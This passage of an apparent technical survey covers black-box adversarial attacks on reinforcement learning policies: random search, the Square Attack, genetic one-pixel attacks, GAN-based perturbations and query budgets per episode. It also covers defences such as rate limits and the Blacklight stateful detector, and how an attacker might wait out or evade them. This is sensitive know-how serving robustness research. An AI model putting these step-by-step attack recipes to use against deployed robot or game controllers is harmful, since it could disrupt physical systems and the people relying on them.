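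No other way of combining the answers would fix this, because eight slopes determine only the part of the gradient that lies in the eight-dimensional space spanned by the directions. On average, that part accounts for 8/301,056 of the gradient's squared length, or about 0.003%. If L were linear and equally steep in every coordinate, BadWAM's eight steps would shift it by at most about 0.4% as much as steps using the gradient's exact signs would.

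The attacker may learn even less from the first pair of queries, because the distance from the clean plan has no slope at the clean image. If the search starts there, the choice between u and −u is nearly random, although either step moves the attacker away from this flat spot.

An accurate gradient therefore can't explain why BadWAM works. More likely, these policies are fragile to almost any perturbation of this size, and choosing the most disruptive of a few random candidates adds a little more damage. The second version of the attack is consistent with this explanation, since it cut the joint model's success rate to 67.8% with one perturbed query per replan, when even a single two-sided difference needs two.

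Li and colleagues also report that, on RoboTwin, BadWAM's perturbations followed the edges in the image more closely than noise did and were more concentrated in particular places. The method can do little to make perturbations follow edges, because its directions do not depend on the image and eight choices between u and −u can lead to only 256 end points. Some of the concentration would appear even if the attacker ignored every query result, because after eight steps about a quarter of the values are back at zero while others are at the limit.

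A poor gradient estimate matters more when the attacker needs one particular action than when any large change will do. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed image patches to make a robot policy take a chosen action across many scenes and instructions. They limited the patch's area but not its content. Their pixel-based search estimated gradients from random directions, using 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates. After more than 200,000 queries, the robot failed 42.3% of its simulated tasks with the resulting patch in view, only slightly more than the 39.5% it failed with an ordinary patch.

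Han and colleagues then used the same number of queries on random directions in the compressed representation of an image-generating diffusion model, and the failure rate rose to 86.0%. That representation has far fewer values than the patch has pixels, and a small change to it alters whole shapes and textures instead of changing each pixel independently.

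## Random search and evolutionary search

Random search chooses each change to the perturbation at random instead of using a gradient. The attacker proposes a change, queries the policy once, keeps the change only if the objective improves, and then repeats the process. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to Rastrigin in 1963.

The three-input policy from the earlier examples had L(s) = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5s₃² and a true observation of (1, 1, 1). The attacker wants L below zero and may change each input by up to 0.4. Suppose the attacker starts with every input 0.4 too high and tries moving one at a time to 0.4 too low:

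| Perturbed observation | L | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1.4, 1.4) | 2.38 | Starting point |
| (0.6, 1.4, 1.4) | 0.78 | Keep |
| (0.6, 0.6, 1.4) | 1.58 | Discard |
| (0.6, 1.4, 0.6) | −0.02 | Keep, and the action changes |

This reaches the same point as finite differences with four queries instead of six. The order doesn't matter here because each input's effect is independent of the others. BadWAM's updates are similar, but they always follow the better of two opposite directions, even when both make the objective worse.

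### When to skip the gradient

Random search compares outputs after full-sized changes, so it can work where small test steps show nothing. Suppose a policy rounds its scores to two decimal places and L has a slope of 0.05 in each pixel. A central difference with a step of 0.01 in one pixel changes L by 0.001, which rounding usually hides. Moving a block of 100 such pixels from −8/255 to +8/255 changes L by about 0.31. Large changes also help when the output is flat near the true observation, or so jagged that its local slope is misleading.

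Random search also suits discrete choices, such as which pixel to change. A pixel's row and column are whole numbers, so L has no slope between positions. Measuring the slope of L in every pixel's brightness and picking the steepest takes 14,112 queries for one 84 by 84 frame. Those slopes also describe tiny changes in brightness, and might not predict the effect of changing a pixel from black to white.

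On a smooth objective with many inputs, random search can be much slower than gradient estimation. Suppose L is linear and equally steep in all 28,224 values of an Atari stack. An attacker who starts from random signs and tests one value per query achieves about 0.7% of the largest possible shift in L after 200 queries. Estimating the gradient from random directions achieves 4.8% with the same number.

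Changing whole blocks can reverse this. The stack contains only 196 blocks of 12 by 12 values, so if all the slopes within each block had the same sign, the attacker could find the best sign for every value with 197 queries. Real gradients are less uniform, but neighbouring slopes tend to be similar.

Random search can also get stuck when two changes would help together but each makes the objective worse alone. If the policy returns only its chosen action, the search gets no guidance until that action changes. When the output varies randomly, the attacker may keep a useless change because of one lucky result, then reject real improvements that don't beat it. Querying the current perturbation again before each comparison reduces this problem but doubles the number of queries.

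### The Square Attack

The Square Attack is a standard random search for image classifiers. The loss it minimises is the margin with the sign reversed. The version with a bound on each pixel works as follows:

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe raises or lowers the original values by ε, with a random sign for each colour channel.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel, then sets every value in the square to ε above or below the original.
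3. The attacker queries the classifier and keeps the square if the loss falls.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with progressively smaller squares, and stops as soon as the label changes.

Every value of the perturbation stays at plus or minus the bound throughout the search, except where the image would become brighter than white or darker than black, so the attacker only has to search over signs. The best perturbation for a linear function has this form, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful perturbations against real classifiers usually do too.

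The attack uses squares to exploit the way convolutional networks process images in patches. With 10,000 iterations available, the attacker halves the area of the squares after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. On an 84 by 84 frame, squares that initially cover 5% of the area shrink from 19 pixels wide to 7 after 200 iterations and 1 after 8,000. The initial area is the only setting the attacker has to choose.

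On three ImageNet classifiers, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous attack with the same kind of bound. It sometimes succeeded more often than white-box attacks, because some defences make gradients uninformative without making the classifier robust.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search reaches points where the gradient is close to zero, and that the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The proof assumes that the objective is smooth, that the perturbation is unbounded, and that the random changes meet a condition that the Square Attack's square-shaped changes do not directly satisfy. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the Square Attack converges. Even if it did, a point with a small gradient might not be a successful attack.

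### Random search on robot policies

Schott and colleagues list the Square Attack in their survey but cite no test of it on a policy. A limited literature search found one such test, in a 2025 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared attacks on camera-controlled simulated robots. They also tested SimBA, a greedy search that takes small steps along a set of perpendicular directions, trying up to two candidates per direction. The table compares both searches with projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that takes repeated small steps along the exact gradient. Rewards are averages over ten random seeds.

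| Task | No attack | Square Attack, 202 queries per step | SimBA, 400 queries per step | Projected gradient descent, 20 queries per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 183 | 52 | 151 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 752 | 69 | 343 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 258 | 33 | 118 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 871 | 2.7 | 232 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 652 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

SimBA did more damage than projected gradient descent on four of the five tasks, and more than the white-box maximal action difference attack on three. An attack that uses exact gradients may not be the strongest if it takes only a few steps or optimizes a less effective objective.

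Huang and colleagues tested five image attacks. The Square Attack did less damage than projected gradient descent on every task, and none on Reacher Hard, although its perturbations were the most noticeable of the five by a standard measure of how far a set of images has moved from the originals.

The small query budget may be part of the reason. If the attacker compresses the schedule from 10,000 iterations to 200, squares that start at 5% of the frame are at most five pixels wide for the last 180 queries. The attack was also designed for classifiers, and a continuous action has no label to change. An attacker has to choose a different objective and stopping rule, and stopping at the first change in the action would achieve very little. Huang and colleagues do not specify their objective or stopping rule in the main paper, so the result may reflect a poor adaptation rather than a weakness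 of random search.

SimBA's success is also hard to interpret. The main paper does not specify whether the search directions were individual pixel values or broad patterns. With individual values, 400 queries could change at most 400 of 21,168 values, or under 2%, while with broad patterns each step would change the whole image. The main paper also does not compare SimBA with random noise, so the results do not separate the effect of the search from the fragility of the policies.

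### Evolving a few bad pixels

An evolutionary search works on several candidates at once and uses the best ones to make new ones. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) applied one such method, differential evolution, to image classifiers. Each new candidate competes only with its own parent, which keeps one early success from taking over the population. The attacker needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients, so the network doesn't have to be differentiable.

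Qu and colleagues applied the idea to Atari policies with a genetic algorithm. A candidate is a list of pixels, with a row, a column and a new brightness for each, so changing n pixels takes only 3n numbers. To attack one frame:

1. The attacker creates ten random candidates and queries the policy with each one to get its margin.
2. The attacker keeps the best two.
3. The attacker makes four new candidates by crossover, which joins the first part of one list to the second part of another, and four by mutation, which adds small random numbers to a list.
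4. The attacker evaluates the new population and repeats steps 2 and 3, stopping when the margin is positive or after 400 evaluations.

Crossover is most useful when the attacker changes several pixels. If one candidate has a good first pixel and another has a good second pixel, a child can inherit both. With only one pixel, crossover may combine the row of one candidate with the column of another, producing a position that may have little in common with either.

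The published mutation rule adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If positions are in whole pixels, this almost never moves a pixel, because the noise would have to reach 0.5, or five standard deviations. The code presumably scales positions to between 0 and 1 first, so that 0.1 corresponds to about eight pixels.

One frame has 7,056 pixels, each of which can take 255 new values, so there are about 1.8 million possible single-pixel changes. The search tests at most 0.02% of them. If it often succeeds, either many single-pixel changes work or selection quickly leads it to the few that do. Random sampling would succeed half the time with 400 queries if 0.17% of the changes worked. Qu and colleagues did not test random pixels as a baseline, so their results don't show how much the evolutionary part adds.

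### Four training algorithms and six games

Qu and colleagues attacked fully trained policies from a public collection, each trained for 40 million steps. The policies had been trained with DQN, PPO, A2C or ACKTR, which is related to A2C but uses a more elaborate update rule, and they played Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. Qu and colleagues varied the number of changed pixels from one to ten and ran each attack 30 times, perturbing only frames where the policy's confidence in its action was above average.

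On Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked frame cut the scores of all four policies by more than half. On Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN's score from 10,000 points to zero. In most of the games, changing four pixels made the policies fail almost completely.

A high score without an attack did not mean that a policy was robust. On Space Invaders, A2C scored higher than DQN without an attack, but its score fell faster as the attack changed more pixels.

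Qu and colleagues also fixed the number of perturbed pixels at four and attacked more frames by lowering the threshold for how certain the policy had to be before they attacked a frame. On Breakout, the PPO, A2C and ACKTR policies soon scored zero. On Qbert, every policy eventually fell below 2,000 points, including a PPO policy that normally scored 14,000. On Pong and Seaquest, the PPO policies were the most sensitive, while the DQN policies were little affected until the threshold was almost zero. Qu and colleagues infer that the same threshold led to far fewer attacked frames for DQN, so the result need not mean that DQN is more robust.

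These perturbations change few pixels, but each chosen pixel can take any brightness from 0 to 255, so there is no useful bound on the change to a single value. The Euclidean distance is still modest, since changing one pixel from black to white gives the same distance as changing every pixel in the frame by about three brightness steps. But a person may easily notice one white pixel on a black background and miss a three-step change across the whole frame.

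Atari games may be unusually vulnerable to this kind of change. In an 84 by 84 frame, the Breakout ball is only a pixel or two across, so one bright pixel can resemble a second ball. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood would remove the false pixel, but probably the real ball too.

The experiments show how few pixels an attacker needs to change, but not how well the search would do under a tight bound on brightness. The genetic algorithm maximises the margin, although Schott and colleagues describe it in their survey as maximising the KL divergence.

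### Images that look natural

Yu and Sun designed advRL-GAN to produce altered frames that look like real frames from the game. The attack trains a network to alter frames instead of running a separate search for each one. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. To alter a frame, the attacker encodes it as a short list of features, shifts those features, and decodes the result.

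At each training step, the attacker makes two queries:

1. The attacker submits the clean frame and reads which action the victim ranks lowest.
2. The attacker submits the altered frame, and the victim carries out the action it chooses. The attacker then observes the reward and the next frame.

The first query is off-trajectory, and the second is executed. Training takes 800,000 steps, or about 1.6 million queries, and the finished attack needs none. The attacker never uses the victim's gradients, but it does need to know the victim's lowest-ranked action, which an ordinary game-playing interface would not reveal.

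The attacker's networks learn from the victim's reward with its sign reversed, through the REINFORCE algorithm, and from several other losses. One of these is meant to push the victim towards its lowest-ranked action, but the printed formula can't do so. It multiplies the same quantity by a weight for each action and adds up the results. Because the weights always sum to one, the total is the same whichever action is lowest. The code presumably used something else, because when Yu and Sun removed this loss, the victim's Pong score recovered from −12.07 to about 20.5, almost exactly its score without an attack. The reversed reward alone was therefore not enough on that game.

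The main results cover three Atari games and are averaged over ten trials. The transfer column gives the lowest score among the transfer attacks Yu and Sun tested.

| Game | No attack | Best transfer attack | advRL-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.83 | 44.40 | 38.23 |
| Pong | 20.62 | 19.50 | −12.07 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,890 | 1,766.7 |

Yu and Sun's attack has a small advantage on Breakout and Chopper Command and a large one on Pong. But the Pong comparison used fast gradient sign perturbations with ε of only 0.001 or 0.003. Xiao and colleagues found that a transfer attack with ε = 0.005 reduced their Pong policy's score to −14. Yu and Sun's result therefore shows that their attack works where very small transferred perturbations fail, but it doesn't show that transfer attacks fail on Pong in general.

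Yu and Sun measure the size of a perturbation by the average absolute change per pixel, which was 0.000095 on Breakout, or about a fortieth of a brightness step. But the attack concentrates its changes around the ball and paddle. If a frame has 84 by 84 pixels, changing a single pixel by about 170 brightness steps would give the same average. A small average therefore doesn't guarantee that a person would miss the change, and Yu and Sun did not ask people to judge how natural the frames looked.

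The discriminator made the changes smaller but sometimes weakened the attack. On Pong, removing it lowered the victim's score by another 8.6 points, to nearly the minimum, but made the average change about 19 times as large.

### Random samples against gradient steps

*RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) used random samples both to train policies and to attack them. The method learns from a fixed set of recorded experience instead of interacting with the environment. At each training step, it draws 10 or 20 perturbed observations at random within the bound and finds the one that changes the policy's action distribution most. It then trains the policy to respond to that observation more as it would to the true one. It trains the value estimates similarly.

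For evaluation, Yang and colleagues compared two attackers that had access to the policy and its value estimates. The first picked the best of 50 random perturbations, and the second took ten gradient steps from each of 20 random perturbations. They tested both attackers on two objectives, causing the largest change in the action distribution and causing the action with the lowest estimated value. They ran the attacks on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with perturbation bounds of up to 0.3 on normalised sensor readings.

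Gradient-based attacks reduced performance more, while unselected random noise had little effect. RORL lost less performance than two rival methods under every kind of attack, even though it had trained only on randomly sampled perturbations with bounds no larger than 0.07. Its robustness also came from penalising uncertain value estimates near the recorded data, and removing that penalty hurt robustness most.

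The two attackers had unequal resources. Fifty samples take 50 forward passes, while 20 starts with ten steps each take 200 gradient calculations, or about twelve times as much arithmetic. Picking the best of 50 samples is also weaker than random search, because the attacker draws each sample independently instead of building on earlier successes.

If the objective were linear and equally steep in all 17 of HalfCheetah's sensor readings, the best of 50 uniform samples would achieve about 30% of the largest possible shift on average. An attacker who perturbed every reading by the maximum allowed amount, then flipped each perturbation's sign in turn and kept the flips that helped, would achieve the full shift with 18 queries. Under the same assumptions, the best of 50 samples for a stack of Atari frames would achieve less than 1%.

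With so few inputs, a black-box attacker can also imitate the gradient steps. If the policy returns its action distribution, the attacker can use 34 queries to compute a nearly exact gradient of the change in that distribution by finite differences. Reproducing all 200 gradient steps would take 6,800 queries per observation.

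## How many queries an attack on a whole episode needs

The attack in the HalfCheetah example uses 6,800 queries to perturb a single observation. A standard HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps, so perturbing every observation this way would take 6.8 million queries.

The budget per step is the number of queries the attacker can make before the policy acts on one observation. The budget per episode is the total over all the steps, and the budget per second is the rate the attacker can sustain. One episode costs

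U + T·c + n·b

queries. U is the number made before the episode starts, and T is the number of steps. At each step, the attacker spends c queries on deciding whether to attack. The attacker runs a search at n of the steps, and each search takes b queries. The number of altered frames does not appear, because an attacker can reuse an old perturbation on a new frame without searching again.

SEBA, the network that Huang and colleagues trained to produce perturbations, makes all 800,000 of its queries during training, so they all count toward U. The attack in the same comparison that makes 400 queries per step would reach that total after 2,000 steps.

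### Why budgets for single images mislead

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually allow 10,000 queries per image and count the attack as a failure if it has not succeeded by then, as in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026). That many queries may be practical for one image, but episodes in one of the Breakout tests by Qu and colleagues averaged 535 frames, and 10,000 queries on each frame would total 5.35 million.

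The table shows how many queries an attack needs to search at every frame of such an episode. The last column assumes 15 decisions a second, because Atari games run at 60 frames a second and policies usually choose one action every four frames.

| Search at every frame | Queries per frame | Queries per episode | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 7,549,920 | 211,680 |
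| Adaptive sampling, 10 iterations | 1,233 | 659,655 | 18,495 |
| Genetic algorithm | up to 400 | up to 214,000 | up to 6,000 |

These figures compare only the number of queries, not the strength of the attacks. Xiao and colleagues measured the 1,233 queries on a driving simulator, where their attack could change every pixel slightly. Qu and colleagues' genetic algorithm changes a few pixels by any amount and stops as soon as the action changes, so 214,000 is an upper limit.

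An image attack also has no time limit, because a photograph does not change while the attacker searches, whereas a game frame is useless once the policy has acted on it. Studies of image attacks tend to report the mean or median number of queries, but an attacker facing a live policy must also consider the slowest searches, since any search that overruns misses its frame. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran five attacks on an ImageNet classifier, each aiming for a particular wrong label. Four had median query counts ranging from 3,066 to 69,509, and the fifth finished fewer than half its runs within 100,000 queries.

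An attack that makes few queries can also need a lot of computation. The attack in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* saves queries by updating its own two networks 160 times per query. This is worthwhile when queries cost money, but probably not when the attack must finish before the policy acts.

On the other hand, episodes offer savings that collections of photographs do not. Consecutive frames are similar, and many frames hardly affect the score.

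### What fits between an observation and an action

Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the attacker's time limit as

(1 / frame rate) − (the victim's response time)

For a DQN playing Pong at 60 frames a second, this came to 0.0163 seconds. The victim's response time was therefore about 0.0004 seconds, and an attacker querying at the same speed could make about 40 queries in sequence, or more in parallel. But making even the genetic algorithm's 400 queries in 0.0163 seconds would require about 24,500 queries a second. This is four times the average in the table, because the search can't start until the newest frame arrives.

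The time limit also applies to attacks that don't query the victim. Fan and colleagues use their own substitute models to search for a new perturbation at every control step, and each search has to finish before the robot acts.

BadWAM searches only when its slower victim, a robot-arm policy, replans. Li and colleagues tested from 1 to 32 perturbed queries per replan, using the version of the attack that tries to keep the predicted future images plausible. These counts exclude the one query on the clean image.

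| Policy | Task success, 1 query | Task success, 32 queries | Time per replan, 1 query | Time per replan, 32 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67.8% | 60.3% | 2.59 s | 28.68 s |
| IDM | 72.1% | 65.9% | 2.79 s | 30.94 s |

Each extra query took almost a second. Li and colleagues caution that their prototype also collects extensive statistics, so these times do not show how fast an optimised attack would be.

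The additional queries added fairly little to the attack's effect. Under random noise alone, the joint model's success rate was 71.0%. One query lowered it by 3.2 points, and 32 queries lowered it by 10.7. Most of the drop came by 16 queries, where the success rate was 63.0% for the joint model and 67.0% for the IDM model. With 800 attempts per setting, the further drops at 32 queries are small enough to be due to chance.

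Increasing the perturbation bound reduced success far more than adding queries did. At 16 queries per replan, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.06 cut the joint model's success from 97.3% to 63.0%, and raising it to 0.20 cut it to zero. An attacker who can choose between the two should therefore usually take the larger bound, if nobody is likely to notice the change.

### Attacking only a few frames

Since a wrong move in Pong hardly matters while the ball is far from the paddle, an attacker can save queries by waiting until it is close. Qu and colleagues look for such moments by measuring how certain the policy is of its action. With m possible actions and probabilities p₁ to p_m, they compute the normalised entropy

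H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_m log p_m) / log m

The normalized entropy H of the policy's action distribution is 1 when every action is equally likely and close to 0 when one action dominates. For four actions with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, H is about 0.12. The attacker chooses a threshold and searches only on frames where H is below it. In Pong, the low-entropy frames were the ones with the ball near the paddle.

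On Breakout, changing one pixel in each of six frames per episode, on average, reduced a DQN's score from 224 to 13.7. These were about 1% of the frames, or roughly one per life, since the player has five lives. In the same setting, a PPO policy's score also fell sharply, with 27 attacked frames.

These results show that attacking a few frames can be enough, but not how much the entropy rule contributes, because Qu and colleagues did not compare it with choosing six frames at random. Low entropy is also only a rough sign that a frame matters. For a DQN, entropy depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the ideal Q-values by ten without changing the best actions, but the softmax would then have much lower entropy, so the same threshold would select more frames.

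Frames where the policy is very certain may also be harder to attack, because the action probabilities barely change under small perturbations. An attacker with a tight bound might do better on a slightly less important frame where the action is easier to change.

To apply the rule, the attacker must read the action probabilities at every frame, including those it leaves alone. For the Breakout episode, this takes 535 queries, one per frame, though the attacker alters only six frames. Six searches of up to 400 queries each add at most 2,400, for a total of at most 2,935. This is about a seventieth of the number needed to search at every frame. If each search succeeded after 20 queries, deciding when to attack would take over 80% of the total.

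An attacker who can see the probabilities the victim computes in normal play could avoid these extra queries by using each frame's entropy to decide whether to attack the next one, at the risk of reacting a frame late. A successful attack also saves queries by ending the game sooner. Qu and colleagues found that episodes became shorter as they attacked more frames.

### Starting from the last solution

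When the ball has moved only slightly since the last attacked frame, the same pixel may fool the policy again. Qu and colleagues tested this by adding the best perturbation from the previous attacked frame to the genetic algorithm's starting population. They attacked four randomly chosen frames in each of six games and ran the search ten times per frame, with and without this warm start.

The warm start generally made the search much faster. It easily changed the action on several frames in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Qbert where a random start took far longer or failed. In some cases the old perturbation worked without any search.

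With a warm start, attacking a frame takes at least two queries, one to get the policy's normal action and another to check that the old perturbation still changes it. At that rate, attacking all 535 frames would take 1,070 queries. Real episodes would need more, since the old perturbation will sometimes fail. Qu and colleagues tested 24 frames in isolation and did not report a total for a whole episode, so the actual saving is unknown.

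The same idea works for gradient-based searches, where the attacker can start from the last perturbation instead of zero. Reusing the perturbation should help most when consecutive frames are nearly identical and least after a sudden change, such as a new level or a lost life. It can also trap a search that accepts only improvements, because the old perturbation may be good enough to keep but far from the best one for the new frame.

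### One perturbation for the rest of the episode

Xiao and colleagues go further and stop querying after the first k frames. They estimate the gradient at each of these frames, average the estimates, and compute a single perturbation from the average, which they add to every later frame.

The attacker can save more queries by estimating gradients on only a fifth of the first k frames, chosen by the variance of their Q-values. A high variance means that the policy's estimated returns differ widely between actions. With k = 60, full finite-difference estimates on the 12 chosen frames take 169,344 queries in total. In the Breakout episode, this plan would use about 2% as many queries as a full estimate at every frame, while still altering 475 frames.

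| Plan for a 535-frame episode | Queries | Frames altered |
|---|---|---|
| Full finite differences at every frame | 7,549,920 | 535 |
| Full finite differences on 12 of the first 60 frames, then reuse | 169,344 | 475 |
| Adaptive sampling on the same 12 frames, then reuse | about 14,800 | 475 |
| Genetic algorithm on six low-entropy frames | up to 2,935 | 6 |

The two reuse rows don't include the readings used to choose the 12 frames. These readings add at most 60 queries, or none if the attacker can see the Q-values that the victim computes anyway.

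On the driving simulator, a perturbation based on all of the first k frames did nearly as much damage as its white-box counterpart. Ten frames were too few for an accurate estimate, but 60 worked reasonably well. Only 10 were enough on Pong, while on Enduro 160 worked better than 10 or 60. Xiao and colleagues found at least one suitable k for every task, but an attacker would not know it in advance. Finding it would take test episodes, whose queries count toward U.

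The attacker can add the perturbation in real time but cannot compute it that fast, although Xiao and colleagues class this attack as fast enough for real time. Tekgul and Marchal timed the white-box version on Pong, and computing the perturbation took 5.3 to 7.2 seconds for three policies, even with exact gradients. The attacker would have to pause the game or let it continue for about 102 decisions on average before the perturbation was ready. The finite-difference version needs thousands of queries to replace each exact gradient, so it would probably take longer.

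The attacker can avoid the wait by computing the perturbation from a recorded episode and using it in a new one. Tekgul and Marchal tested this with exact gradients and ε = 0.01. A DQN's score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0.5 in Freeway. Adding the precomputed perturbation took 0.027 milliseconds. They did not test estimated gradients, but a black-box attacker could follow the same plan and make every query before the episode starts.

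This saving depends on how similar the frames are. When Tekgul and Marchal tried the same averaging method on unrelated ImageNet photographs, it fooled a classifier on at most 30% of them. Atari episodes are unusually repetitive. In a more varied task such as driving, a perturbation computed on one stretch of road might work less well when the car later enters a tunnel.

### Testing the proof behind the choice of frames

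Xiao and colleagues justify choosing high-variance frames with a corollary. It states that, for any two time steps, attacking the one with the higher variance in Q-values leads to an expected return that is at least as low. Their proof compares attacks at step m and a later step n. If the attack changes action a to â, and the victim then continues undisturbed, the losses are

γᵐ [Q(s_m, a_m) − Q(s_m, â_m)]  and  γⁿ [Q(s_n, a_n) − Q(s_n, â_n)]

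This is the performance difference lemma with a single changed action, and it is correct. However, the proof then wrongly infers from a higher variance that the two Q-values in the brackets differ by more. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 at one step, and 10, 5 and 5 at another. The sample variances are 30.3 and 8.3. If the attack makes the agent take the second-best action at each step, the agent loses 1 at the high-variance step and 5 at the low-variance step, ignoring discounting.

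The proof also assumes that the high-variance step has the larger range of Q-values. The example satisfies that assumption, with ranges of 10 and 5, but the conclusion still fails. The conclusion would hold if the attacker could always force the worst action, but then the range alone would determine the loss and the variance would be unnecessary. With only two actions, variance and loss always rank steps in the same order, apart from discounting.

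The proof also depends on the order of the steps. If the high-variance step comes later, it must come soon afterwards or cause a large enough loss to outweigh the discount. With γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps later must be more than 2.7 times as large as the earlier one. The corollary states neither condition. The order doesn't matter if the attacker cares about the undiscounted score.

Even a correct version of the corollary would not justify the method. The corollary is about which frame to attack, but Xiao and colleagues use the selected frames to estimate a gradient and then perturb later frames. Gradients from important moments might well produce a perturbation that works at later important moments, but the corollary does not imply this.

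The experiments give some support for choosing frames by variance. On the driving simulator, perturbations based on the fifth of frames with the highest variance did more damage than those based on the fifth with the lowest. This shows that the lowest-variance frames are a poor choice, but a comparison with randomly chosen frames would better test whether the attacker gains anything from computing the variance.

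### Rate limits and detectors of repeated queries

A defender who hosts the policy on a server can count the queries. A controller needs one action per time step, so the defender, unlike the owner of a public image service, knows exactly how many queries to expect. If the server accepted only one extra query per decision, none of the attacks in the tables that search during play would finish in time. An attacker preparing a reusable perturbation could still spread the queries over a longer period. At 15 extra queries a second, 169,344 queries would take just over three hours.

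Other defences detect near-duplicate queries, since most query-based attacks submit many slightly different versions of one input. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence that stores each account's recent queries and flags a new one if it is too close to several earlier ones. Neither this defence nor a rate limit can stop an attacker who queries a private copy of the policy, because the defender never sees those queries.

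Blacklight, the detector by Li, Shan and colleagues, compares each query with those from all accounts. It works as follows:

1. The detector rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that small perturbations mostly disappear.
2. It converts every run of 20 or 50 consecutive pixel values into a hash, a short code that changes completely if any value in the run changes.
3. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint.
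4. It flags the query if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of an earlier query.

On four image datasets, Blacklight detected four of the five attacks within seven queries on average, and the Boundary Attack within 48. When it rejected the flagged queries, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. When the attacks were shortened to ten queries each, Blacklight still detected at least 91% of the runs for three of the five methods, so even BadWAM's 17 queries per replan might be enough for it to be detected.

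An attacker can wait for the defender to clear Blacklight's stored fingerprints, perhaps once a day. At that rate, the fastest attack on a classifier for small images would take about three years. An attacker searching on a live game frame can't wait even a second, but one preparing a reusable perturbation could wait.

These detectors rely on ordinary queries differing from each other. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) states this assumption explicitly and proves that, in a simple model, reducing false alarms also lowers the highest possible detection rate. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold to flag 0.1% of a set of unrelated photographs, but a policy's inputs are consecutive frames of the same scene.

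A rough count suggests that Blacklight would flag ordinary Atari play. An 84 by 84 frame contains 7,007 runs of 50 pixels. When a ball two pixels wide and two pixels high moves to a new position, it changes about 200 of them, or 3%, so nearly all of the fingerprint would still match.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, found the same problem with real video. They gave Blacklight 100 harmless sequences of 50 consecutive camera frames. It flagged all 100 with its small-image settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. When they tuned it to reduce false alarms, it flagged none of the camera sequences but detected only 53 and 41 of 100 attacks. Natural similarity between frames therefore weakens this kind of detector, at least for image classifiers.

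Lee and colleagues solve this by adding a second check. Once the detector has found a group of similar queries, it tests whether the classifier's scores for one label are correlated over time. An attack tends to push the score steadily in one direction, while they expect the scores for harmless frames to vary independently. The combined detector caught all 100 attacks on each dataset and flagged none of the camera sequences.

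That expectation is doubtful for a policy. As a ball approaches the paddle, the score for moving left may rise over many frames without any attack. The second check might therefore raise false alarms on policies. Tekgul and Marchal observed that a policy's consecutive actions are related in a consistent way during normal play, and built a detector for disruptions to this pattern. Lee and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and Blacklight and the 2019 detector were also tested only on these.

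A false alarm also does more harm when the model is a policy. Li, Shan and colleagues recommend rejecting suspicious queries instead of banning accounts, because an honest user of an image service loses little from an occasional rejection. But if the server rejects a robot's query, the robot has no new action for that time step. Counting queries per time step avoids this problem, because a normal frame arrives once, while an attacker submits many versions of it during a search.

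## When the episode return is the only feedback

Suppose an attacker sticks a faintly patterned film over a robot's camera lens. The policy receives the same perturbation at every step, and the attacker's only feedback is the episode's return, which measures how well the run went. The attacker cannot make off-trajectory queries, so testing another perturbation takes another episode, and a thousand time steps may produce only one return value.

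An attacker who sees the reward at every step gets far more information than one who sees only the episode return. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), for example, the attacker can observe the victim's reward for every transition and its behaviour in every state, and has a replica of the environment. At the other extreme, the attacker may learn only whether the victim succeeded or failed, which is at most one bit per episode, and about 0.29 bits on average if the victim succeeds 95% of the time.

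An attacker who intercepts observations digitally can usually read them as well as change them, and those observations may reveal the reward. For example, the score in Pong is on the screen, and a running robot's sensor readings include its speed. The return is therefore the only feedback mainly when an attacker can place something in front of the sensor but cannot read its output.

### The cost of one fixed perturbation

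Let J(δ) be the victim's expected return when the attacker adds the same perturbation δ to every observation. One episode gives J(δ) plus noise with standard deviation σ, which comes from random starting positions, random actions and chance events in the environment. The attacker wants the gradient of J at δ = 0, which has d entries, one for each input, and length g.

The attacker can use the two-point estimator with random ±1 directions, at the price of one episode per query. For a direction u and a probe size c, the attacker runs one episode with cu added and one with cu subtracted:

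[R(cu) − R(−cu)] / 2c ≈ u·∇J + noise

Each return has variance σ², so the difference has variance 2σ². Dividing by 2c turns this into σ²/2c². The attacker then multiplies the result by u, which copies the error into all d entries and gives it an expected squared length of dσ²/2c². Averaging over m pairs of episodes divides this by m. The noise error is therefore as large as the gradient itself when

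m = dσ² / (2c²g²)

Adding the error from the random directions themselves, (d − 1)g²/m, gives a total of

[(d − 1)g² + dσ²/2c²] / m

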